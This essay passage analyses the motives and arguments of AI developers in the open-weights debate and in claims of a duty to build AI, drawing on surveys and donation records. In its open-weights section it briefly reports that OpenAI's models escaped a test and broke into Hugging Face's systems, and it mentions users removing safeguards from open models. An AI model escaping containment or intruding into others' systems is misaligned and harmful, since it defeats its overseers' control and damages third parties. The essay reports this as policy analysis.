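Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave a similar mixture of reasons in a 2024 interview with 36Kr. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary lead, since it had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He thought the company lost little by publishing, and that openness brought respect and attracted talent because engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. He described openness as more a cultural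 matter than a commercial one. He also thought that China should contribute to innovation instead of relying on other people's. Recruitment is surely a commercial benefit too, but Liang could worry less about sales because his hedge fund was paying for the research.

Independent developers seldom have a business to protect. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), by David Gray Widder and colleagues, reports interviews with contributors to an open-source tool for making deepfakes, synthetic videos that put one person's face on another's body. The contributors felt they could do little about misuse, partly because an open licence lets people use the software for any purpose and partly because they expected the technology to arrive anyway. Yet they accepted some responsibility and set norms within their community about which uses they would help with. Pay is unlikely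 to explain these beliefs, but they are still convenient. Someone chose the licence, and a person who gives up control over how others use a tool can't then cite that lack of control as an excuse.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. According to LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* (2026), Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and former White House adviser, responded on 17 July that open models become ungovernable after release. He thought the United States did not need to ban Chinese ones, because its agencies could create enough legal uncertainty to make regulated companies avoid them. Within days the press reported that the Trump administration was again considering a ban. A group of 179 start-ups wrote to the White House to defend foreign open models. AI Central's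 *Cui Bono* explains that the start-ups need these models as a cheaper alternative to the leading companies' products.

Huang published the larger coalition's letter on 24 July with 25 signatories, and more than 270 had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list. Google and OpenAI joined within days. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout and reported accusations that the company was protecting its business.

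OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed ones restrict cybersecurity work. This is an example of open weights helping a defender. Closed companies could relax their restrictions for defenders they have vetted, though a victim in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

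Observers quickly compared each party's position with its interests. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, did so most even-handedly. He included his own profession but left out Google because of his job there.

| Party | Position in July 2026 | What it sells or needs | Who points this out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells chips, and gains if many organisations train and run models | Artzi; Hindustan Times |
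| Hugging Face | Signed | Runs a platform for sharing models and data | Artzi |
| Meta | Signed | Earns money from advertising, so free models hurt its rivals more than itself | Hindustan Times |
| Palantir | Signed | Builds custom open-weight models for US agencies with Nvidia | AI Central |
| Academics | Mostly supported open models | Need models they can study | Artzi |
| OpenAI | Signed within days | Has a valuation that open models threaten | Artzi |
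| Anthropic | Did not sign, but opposed a ban | Has a valuation that open models threaten, and would gain from the rules it proposes | Artzi; Hindustan Times |

The pattern is strong but has exceptions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* claims that none of the original signatories sells access to a closed frontier model, but Microsoft's cloud business sells access to OpenAI's. OpenAI and Google signed even though they had an obvious commercial reason not to. A cynic can answer that signing did them no harm and made them look good. But if signing and refusing to sign both count as evidence of self-interest, the theory of self-interest can't predict which companies will sign.

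### What remains once interests are set aside

If everyone in the table said what suited them, their statements should barely change our minds about whether open weights make the world safer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Nvidia would praise open weights with 95% probability if they made the world safer and with 90% probability if they didn't. Someone who began 50% confident that they do should move only to about 51% on hearing the praise. The same reasoning applies to warnings from a company that sells closed models, such as Anthropic. Discounting either company's testimony gives us no reason to believe the other's, so we have to look at the arguments.

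Admissions are more informative because a party has less reason to make false ones. The signatories of the letter that Microsoft hosts admit that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are difficult to trace. In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei admits that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses, give customers more control, and are a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He also says that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. The two sides therefore disagree about much less than the publicity suggested. Amodei disputes two of the letter's claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

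The evidence on whether open models help attackers or defenders more is mixed, even in computer security. Hugging Face used an open model to contain an intrusion, but Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers have used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Amodei expects attackers to have a large advantage in biology, because defending against a virus would take years even in the best case. The letter's signatories argue only from cybersecurity and do not address this advantage.

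Some people who take the danger seriously still defend open weights. The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, believes that AI could cause human extinction but calls open models the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company while it tests an unreleased model. A closed model is also only a few terabytes of data, so one disloyal employee could leak it. And developers test open models before releasing the weights, and by then similar closed models have been on sale for a while.

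The possibility of accidents and leaks is a good reason to regulate laboratories, as antirez wants, but it doesn't make a release any safer. A leak might never happen, and a thief might keep the model to himself, whereas publication gives it to everyone. Antirez's point about timing is better, because a release should be judged by how much danger it adds to what people can already do. But even if a similar closed model is already on sale, its customers have to get past its safeguards and the company's monitoring, so its dangerous abilities aren't necessarily available to them.

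A delay does give defenders time. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. In nine months, people with access to the best closed models could find and repair many flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable open model. But if Amodei is right about how long it takes to prepare defences against a new pandemic, nine months would not be enough.

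Developers might be able to remove the most dangerous knowledge instead. antirez suggests training open models without certain branches of science, and Amodei cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules. If either method works, a model could be useful for most purposes and still be safe to release. Someone would have to check how easily outsiders could teach it the missing knowledge.

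Amodei wants mandatory tests to answer questions like this before release, with the same rules for open and closed models. Those rules would be harder for open models to pass, because testers could take into account a company's monitoring of its closed model but would have to assume that some users of an open model will remove its safeguards. This would help Anthropic against its open competitors, but it would also reflect a real difference between the two kinds of product, so the proposal could be both self-serving and correct.

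By November 2026 some of the companies best known for openness had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Since these companies compete with Anthropic, their caution is some evidence that warnings about the danger aren't just a sales pitch for closed models. This evidence is fairly weak, because the Chinese government had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and Alibaba may earn more from a model that others can't host. American officials had imposed no restrictions of their own. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose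 Chinese AI use* describes a milder plan to make companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use.

Siegel had warned in July that people can't rely on openness that a company can withdraw. Anyone who had built on Qwen could keep the old weights but had no claim to the new ones.

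## The argument from duty

Developers who think AI could be catastrophic have to explain why they are adding to the danger. Many appeal to duty, but they mean different things by it. They may fear that a careless company would build AI worse, or that a hostile country would, and a few also say that humanity should make way for a better successor. A fact that refutes one of these reasons often doesn't refute the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

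### It will happen anyway

Elon Musk gave the plainest version of this argument on 17 June 2025, at an event in San Francisco that Founderboat's *Elon Musk CEO Tesla / SpaceX / xAI* (2025) identifies as Y Combinator's AI Startup School. He said he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to "make Terminator real", but he came to see that "you can either be a spectator or a participant". By then he had been a participant for about two years. In July 2023 he called his company xAI "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to McBride and Metz's *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (2023).

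If the outcome really is fixed, joining in does neither harm nor good, so a participant can hardly have a duty to join. In July 2025, Elon Musk said he thought AI would most likely be good but wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). That wish has even less to do with duty, since he could watch without building anything.

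A more generous reading is that participants can influence what happens. In the summer of 2026, Fortune reported, Musk proposed that rival companies review each other's frontier models before release. His rivals have more reason to listen to him because he runs one of these companies. But if his influence is the justification, he has to show that he uses it well.

Calling powerful AI "inevitable" also ignores timing. Even if somebody will certainly build it, one more developer may make it arrive sooner. Dario Amodei believes that an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, someone who brings AI forward by a year does serious harm even though it was coming anyway.

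Employees can use the argument more plausibly than founders. If an engineer turns down a job, someone else can take it, whereas a company may never exist if its founder decides against starting it. The engineers in Yudkowsky and Soares' cynical account make this argument when they take the money because someone else would build AI anyway. But their six- or seven-figure salaries count against it, especially for the best paid, because companies don't usually pay a million dollars a year for someone they could easily replace.

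### Whether it makes a difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. A hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber could give the same excuse. Even so, Glover thinks it is very hard to refute if we judge actions by their consequences, as he does.

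Glover first distinguishes making no difference from making a small difference. Suppose 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl. Before the second raid, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl, which is too little for any villager to notice. The villagers lose all 10,000 beans both times. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, and he calls this the principle of divisibility.

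The principle applies to AI if the harm comes in degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 researchers together bring dangerous AI forward by a year. Each has then taken about 53 minutes from the time everyone has to prepare. Under the principle, that loss counts even though, like the loss of one bean, nobody would notice it.

Divisibility gives a researcher no reason to refuse a job that an equally good one would fill the same day, because the world loses the same amount of time either way. In such cases, Glover looks for side effects. The weapons scientist could have done something useful elsewhere, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research because he does it. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly improve the moral climate of science, whereas a disappointed applicant would only have complained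 about the shortage of jobs. Glover wrote, in a sentence reproduced on Stafforini's website, that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". And if the scientist takes the job while campaigning against such work, people will think him a hypocrite.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may be an example. Alberto writes that concerns about AI safety went mainstream after Coxon resigned and posted about it. Anthropic can presumably hire another researcher, but that would not undo the effect on public opinion. Few resignations attract so much attention, though, and Glover admits that side effects will not always be enough to justify refusing a job. He imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and little chance of other work, for whom taking the job might have better consequences.

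Glover uses the term "spiral" for side effects that reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Investment in AI may work similarly, with each new company prompting the others to hurry. Glover warns that it is often impossible to tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will accelerate, so a founder can't be confident that one more company is harmless.

Bernard Williams objected to judging such choices only by their results. In his example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but offer to free nineteen if a visiting foreigner shoots the other one. Williams thought it was not obvious that the visitor should accept, because his integrity matters too. Glover replied that a refusal would keep the visitor morally pure while other people suffered for it. An AI developer could say the same about researchers who refuse to work on frontier AI. But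 the visitor knows that all twenty will die if he refuses and that nineteen will live if he agrees, while nobody who founds an AI company knows the results of either choice with such certainty.

Other critics think Glover excuses people too easily. He sees nothing unfair in failing to vote when one's party will win anyway, because nobody else has to work harder as a result. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, replies that people who care about fairness think it is bad to be unfair whether or not this burdens anyone. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody itself. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he made no difference, but it would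 be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. If five companies together caused a catastrophe, each might be able to say that the other four would have caused it anyway, but Parfit's argument would apply to them equally well.

Glover also considers the worry that people would misuse his reasoning, because most don't think very subtly and tend to favour themselves. In the words of the Pomona College notes, they would "rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior". Glover answers that people understand more than critics assume, and that a moral view can be correct even if it sometimes requires its holders to act on it in secret. The second answer helps little in the case of AI, because founders offer the excuse in public.

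### Better us than the careless

Anthropic has published probably the fullest version of the argument that a developer should build AI because others would do it worse. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

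Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that studying small models is not enough, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only with large models, and researchers need to see how every method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, producing convincing evidence of this will also require large models.

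These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but access doesn't require owning a company that competes to build them. Governments could require existing companies to give outside researchers access. Anthropic adds that an organisation has to learn how to put safety research into real systems quickly, and that commercial success pays for research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. This is plausible, but it means that almost anything profitable for Anthropic also counts as serving its mission, so the company would find it very hard to notice if its commercial aims began to replace its original ones.

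*Core views* acknowledges a conflict. Anthropic says it must avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers far behind the frontier. It had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, but chose to use it for safety research first and released it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also expects rapid progress, but concedes that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

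The software designer Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a note on his website, finds the case unpersuasive because it never discusses how other companies will respond to Anthropic, or the incentives of founders, funders and employees, which he expects to push strongly towards going faster. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of one critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that it later released models it described as frontier. It is hard to check what impression people received in private, but the claim matters because a company that only keeps up with the leaders puts much less pressure on them than one that tries to overtake them.

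Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his co-founders left OpenAI because they felt its leaders were not taking these things seriously. He called the years since "almost a side-by-side experiment" in doing things two ways. We may learn from the comparison which company is more careful, but not whether founding Anthropic made the world safer, because we don't know what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic.

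### When entry lowers the risk

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. All the numbers here are invented. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if the new company stays out. If it enters, it takes over a share *s* of the frontier work that others would have done, and it does that work more safely by a fraction *r*. But its entry also increases rivalry, which raises the risk from everyone's work by a fraction *a*. The risk after entry is then

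*p*(1 − *s* × *r*)(1 + *a*)

Suppose *p* is 20%, the entrant displaces a quarter of the work (*s* = 0.25), and it is half as dangerous as the developers it displaces (*r* = 0.5). Without added rivalry, the risk would fall from 20% to 17.5%. If rivalry raises that lower risk by a tenth (*a* = 0.10), the result is 19.3%, so entry still helps a little. If *a* is 0.15, the risk is 20.1%, slightly higher than if the careful company had stayed out. The two effects cancel when *a* equals *sr*/(1 − *sr*), which is about 0.14 here.

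This threshold does not depend on *p*, so someone who puts the danger at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% should agree about whether entry helps if they agree on the other three numbers. Taking the danger seriously is therefore not in itself a reason to build AI. The threshold does depend heavily on how much safer the entrant is than the others. If it is only 20% safer, the benefit is cancelled once rivalry raises the risk by a little over 5%.

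Nobody has measured *a*. To do so, we would have to know how fast the other companies would have moved, and how many precautions they would have taken, if the entrant had never existed. A founder who wants to build might guess 10% and a critic who dislikes the company might guess 15%. Both can be sincere, and no available evidence can show that either is wrong. People can therefore reach the conclusion they want even if they do the arithmetic correctly.

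When Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, he is in effect hoping that *a* is negative. There is some evidence that it is. According to Alberto, after Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same. One promise in 2026 is limited evidence compared with years of competition for customers, researchers and computing power, but it shows that rivals sometimes copy precautions.

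The model may favour entrants too much, for two reasons. It treats *s* and *a* as separate, but a company displaces its rivals by winning their customers and staff, which also makes them hurry. It also averages the risk over all developers. If one careless company could cause a catastrophe alone, adding a careful company would help little unless it persuaded the careless one to change or put it out of business. But safety research that everybody can use might reduce the risk from the whole industry, and the formula includes this reduction only if we subtract it from *a*.

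### Better our country than a rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for national competition in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies must reach it before China. He also thought a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leader could slow down at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken.

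Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska rely more on gratitude in *The Technological Republic* (2025). They argue that Silicon Valley owes its rise to the United States, so its engineers are obliged to help defend the country. This duty doesn't depend on who is ahead, but an engineer could accept it and still doubt that frontier AI is what the country needs from them. Palantir sells software to the armed forces, so Karp's company earns money by performing the duty he recommends.

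In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is especially awkward for developers who also warn that AI may escape human control, since the winner of a race to build such a system might not benefit from it.

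Even people who want the United States to stay ahead disagree about whether it should hurry. Amodei wants to slow down, provided China doesn't overtake, and The Indian Express reports that he supports limits on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft to preserve the lead. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Donald Trump, who rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto thinks China is so far behind that America could slow down without losing its lead. He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, an understandable view for Chinese readers given Amodei's conditions.

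Another objection is that the reasons given have changed over time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that researchers now defend their work by saying that China would otherwise build AI first, but "that isn't what they said when OpenAI began". They guess that this reason caught on because it sounds right, whether or not it drew people into the field. An email that Altman sent Musk in 2015, before they founded OpenAI, gives this guess some support. Altman thought that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He reached the same conclusion, that they should build AI, with Google as the rival instead of China.

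Defenders of this argument reply that competition with China has since become real, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed in July 2026. That competition can't explain why developers founded their companies earlier, but it can still be a good reason to continue. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had the opposite problem, because they lost their original reason for building the bomb when Germany, the rival they had feared, surrendered before they had finished. American developers may also have helped create the competition they now cite by showing other countries what was possible.

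In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a test of sincerity. Anyone who thought that both an American and a Chinese superintelligence would probably be terrible should at least raise the possibility of a treaty. Amodei's plan of September 2026 partly passes this test, because its last step is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman responded to Trump's refusal by pointing out that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Both men raised the subject after their companies had become leaders, when a slowdown would hurt them least, but also when governments were most likely to listen.

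### Benefits owed to the sick and poor

Amodei has personal reasons to want medicine to advance quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also expects enormous progress in economic development and global peace. Altman put more stress on the poor in *The Intelligence Age* (2024), warning that if the world doesn't build enough infrastructure, AI will be scarce and mostly a tool for the rich.

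A delay of a few years can be fatal for people like Amodei's father. But an argument that counts those deaths also has to count the deaths that haste might cause, and the same applies to Andreessen's case for speed.

One argument from duty is that the sick need cures, but it is not obvious that cures require general-purpose frontier systems. *Core views* mentions that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already speeding up biology. It can't break into a computer or persuade anyone. If specialised systems could provide most of the medical benefits, a duty to the sick would be a reason to build those instead. Amodei could reply that medicine is slow for many reasons, and that only a general system could design experiments, run trials and deal with the paperwork. He may well be right, but a duty to the sick requires building frontier systems only if he is.

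Another difficulty is that a new treatment may not reach the people who need it. Many people in poor countries still die of tuberculosis and malaria, which doctors have long known how to treat. Developers who believe they owe something to these people should care about price and distribution at least as much as scientific progress. Altman does address price, although his solution is to build the data centres that OpenAI wants anyway.

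The sick and poor would also share the risks, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the bargain. Some surely would, since a person with a fatal illness may reasonably accept a large risk for a chance of a cure. But that person's grandchildren have much less to gain from haste.

### A duty to a successor species

Very few developers say AI should replace us. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a quarrel in which Google co-founder Larry Page told Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours humans over digital life. They also quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed us all and called it arrogant to think our form should last forever.

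Sutton's question on its own suggests that our replacement might be acceptable, not that anyone has a duty to bring it about. Page comes closer to claiming a duty, since he insisted that people should pursue his vision. It is hard to accuse either of them of ordinary self-interest, because they would die with everyone else. But the belief that our replacement is acceptable is convenient for someone who wants to build AI quickly, because it makes failing to control AI seem much less serious.

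The best version of the view starts from the reasonable idea that a mind's worth doesn't depend on what it is made of. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it would be a tragedy never to create minds greater than ours, but they deny that a more intelligent system will automatically be a better one. A machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals even if none of them were worthwhile, or it might not be conscious at all. Parents don't usually think they must die for their children to flourish, and even wonderful successors wouldn't justify killing the people who are already here.

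### Conditions for stopping

If a duty to build AI depends on facts, it can become a duty to stop when those facts change. A company that builds AI only because it is safer than its rivals loses its justification when it is no longer safer. The simplest form of Musk's argument would cease to apply only if everyone else stopped building AI, and each new developer makes that less likely.

Anthropic went further than this in 2023. *Core views* describes three possibilities: that AI is fairly easy to make safe, that it is difficult but possible, and that it is practically impossible. In the last case, the company says, nobody should build very advanced AI, and its own role would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm". If making AI safe were nearly impossible, Anthropic might work to halt AI progress while safety research caught up. The company says everyone should assume they may be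 in such a situation until they have enough evidence that they are not. This promise is much more demanding than one to be careful, because in some circumstances Anthropic would have to argue against its own business.

It is hard to know when those circumstances have arrived. *Core views* admits that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. So a company could keep its promise in good faith and recognise the danger only after building the dangerous system. It would also be judging evidence about its own product. An article in Quartz notes that Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", but it also describes his January 2026 essay as partly a positioning statement. If money makes restraint as difficult as he thinks, companies should not be the only judges of when to stop.

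A condition binds a company better if its test is set in advance, outsiders can see the result, and the company loses something by breaking it. In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to promise to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate them. It later made such a pledge, and in 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause. The evaluators Amodei proposed that September would have access similar to that of employees, so they could discover whether a company was following its own rules. But as The Indian Express describes their role, they would verify and report, so they could expose a broken promise but could not stop a training run.

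Developers who believe several duty arguments at once are even harder to hold to a commitment to stop. If Anthropic found that it was no safer than OpenAI, Amodei could still say that an American company should lead. If China then agreed to stop, he could say that patients were waiting for cures. This would not be dishonest, because an action can have several good reasons, and he has called for a slowdown while believing in all three. But a condition attached to only one reason will not stop someone who has two others. To commit himself to stopping, he would have to say in advance how much danger would outweigh the cures and the American lead together.

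## How common these beliefs are

Nearly everyone quoted so far chose to publish an opinion about AI, and many of them run companies. Their colleagues may think differently. To find out how many developers share these views, we need to also survey people who don't volunteer their opinions. The best such survey covers technology founders in general rather than AI founders specifically, and is almost ten years old.

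### Technology founders in 2017

In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed technology founders and chief executives for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. They wrote to 4,245 people drawn at random from Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry, and 691 replied (16%). They excluded 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, leaving about 600. Most were millionaires, and 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, against 9% for Donald Trump. In the same week, the researchers surveyed political donors and the general public for comparison.

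In one question, respondents said whether they would want a government that provided only defence and policing and left everyone free to earn what they could. In another, they chose among four combinations of positions on regulating business and taxing the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

| Group | Agreed with the libertarian statement | Chose redistribution without tight regulation | Chose redistribution with tight regulation |
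|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 23.5% | 60.1% | 17.9% |
| Democratic donors | 5.1% | 34.7% | 62.6% |
| Democrats in the public | 43.8% | 36.3% | 53.8% |
| Republicans in the public | 62.5% | 34.5% | 28.8% |
| Republican donors | 68.4% | 20.9% | 2.8% |

The first column is less reliable than it looks because some people seem to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. About 90% of ordinary Democrats chose redistribution, yet 44% agreed that government should do nothing but defend and police the country, so roughly a third must have endorsed both. The choice among four positions is better evidence because respondents could pick only one.

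Nearly 80% of founders opposed tight regulation, compared with about 40% of ordinary Democrats and 62% of ordinary Republicans. Most founders also wanted it to be easier to fire workers (82%) and wanted unions to have less influence (74%). But 82% supported universal health care even if it raised taxes. So most of them shared the accelerationists' dislike of regulation without wanting a minimal state.

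### Whether self-interest explains the founders' views

Founders benefit when governments leave their companies alone, so Broockman and colleagues tested whether founders opposed regulation only where their own industry stood to gain.

A random half of each group answered a question about whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high. The other half answered a similar question about florists who raise their prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Among the public, only 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans thought Uber's practice was fair, and most people in both parties thought the florists' was unfair.

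This is good evidence against the crude theory that founders defend whatever helps technology companies, but weaker evidence against motivated reasoning. A founder who wants to set his own prices needs a principle that allows it, and the natural one also lets florists set theirs. He might have adopted the principle because it suited him and then applied it consistently.

A second experiment varied the wording of the claim that government regulation of business does more harm than good. When the question named the technology industry instead of business in general, founders' agreement rose by 0.28 points on a four-point scale. Agreement rose more, by 0.46 points, among Democratic donors, who mostly had no stake in the industry. This also suggests that founders weren't simply protecting themselves. But when the question named finance, founders' agreement fell by half a point, leaving a gap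 of 0.78 points between their answers about technology and finance. The gap was the same for Democratic donors and half as large for ordinary Democrats. Compared with ordinary Democrats, founders seem to have made something of an exception for their own industry.

In a third comparison, suggested by a reviewer, Broockman and colleagues asked whether regulation should increase or decrease in three technology industries and three others, including oil and health insurance. Founders opposed regulation more than Democrats did, by about the same amount in both sets of industries. Almost as many founders wanted to weaken public-sector unions (72%) as private-sector ones (76%), although public-sector unions don't bargain with technology companies.

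Founders depart most clearly from their own interests on taxes. In the survey, 83% supported higher taxes on people who earn more than $1 million a year. However, answering a survey doesn't commit founders to paying anything, and the tax would apply to other high earners as well.

In March 2018 the researchers put the same questions to students at Stanford University, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Among computer science students, 57% chose redistribution without tight regulation, almost the same share as among founders, compared with 39% of biology students. Most of these students had never run a company, so experience as a founder can't have produced their views, although they may have been thinking about their future careers. On unions, the computer science students resembled other Democrats rather than founders.

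These findings don't show what founders of AI companies believe now. The survey covered drones and self-driving cars but not general-purpose AI, and it had no questions about openness or a duty to build. It also underrepresented founders whose companies had closed, who may have less faith in markets than those whose companies survived. Someone who opposes strict rules for taxis might well support them for a technology that could kill everyone.

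### Tech workers and AI researchers

Ordinary employees may have different politics from their companies' founders, partly because the people who apply for jobs differ from those who start companies. Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling (2023) concluded that American tech workers are liberal and anti-establishment, which fits poorly with the image of a libertarian workforce. But most tech workers don't build AI models, and people's general politics don't reliably predict what they think about releasing model weights.

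In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it, which is evidence against the claim that the field agrees on openness. But the researchers answered in 2019, when language models were much weaker and few people outside the field used them.

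In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Many researchers therefore accept a serious risk and do the work anyway, and many would like everyone to slow down. Some of them must believe a version of the duty argument, but Grace and colleagues didn't ask respondents why they stayed in the field.

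The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares experts at private companies with those at universities, a kind of comparison that neither of the surveys above was designed to make. Pew surveyed about 1,000 experts in 2024, most of whom it found through AI conferences. About six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, as did about four in ten of those at private companies. We would expect this difference if a salary made people more trusting, but also if trusting people preferred company jobs, or if employees had seen precautions that outsiders hadn't.

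### What staff do with their money

American political campaigns must by law disclose their larger donors and where those donors work, so the records show what some employees of frontier AI companies support. The 2026 congressional elections gave these employees an unusually clear choice.

Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who wrote the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides. Leading the Future, which wants a national framework instead of state laws, opposed him. According to Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna and the two founders of a16z each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave money to Public First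 Action. According to Fortune, safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same AI policies.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reviewed the federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 to see whether staff agreed with their leaders. Scott Wiener, also in the table, is a Californian congressional candidate who has written AI safety laws.

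| Who gave | To whom | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future and a network supporting Trump | $50 million |
| 16 OpenAI employees | Bores | $86,000 |
| 17 OpenAI employees | Wiener | $93,000 |
| 2 OpenAI employees | A committee that backed Bores | $205,000 |
| 1 OpenAI employee | Another committee that backed Bores | $200,000 |
| Dario Amodei | Public First, which supports AI regulation | $1 million |
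| 5 Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2 million |
| 45 Anthropic employees | Bores | $254,000 |
| 34 Anthropic employees | Wiener | about $200,000 |

Anthropic staff who donated were on the same side as their chief executive, but OpenAI staff who donated gave to a candidate whom their president, Greg Brockman, was paying to defeat. An earlier list of donations by people at OpenAI, compiled by the AI policy publication Transformer, includes only one to Leading the Future, made by Brockman. These donations are evidence that the views of OpenAI's leaders are a poor guide to those of its staff. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates and that employees may donate in a personal capacity.

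The donations to Bores don't show that most OpenAI staff want stricter rules. If the company has 5,000 employees, the 16 who gave directly to him would be about 0.3% of them, and the rest could hold any view. An employee who disliked Bores also had little reason to donate, because one person may give a candidate at most $7,000 over a primary and a general election, which is tiny compared with Brockman's millions.

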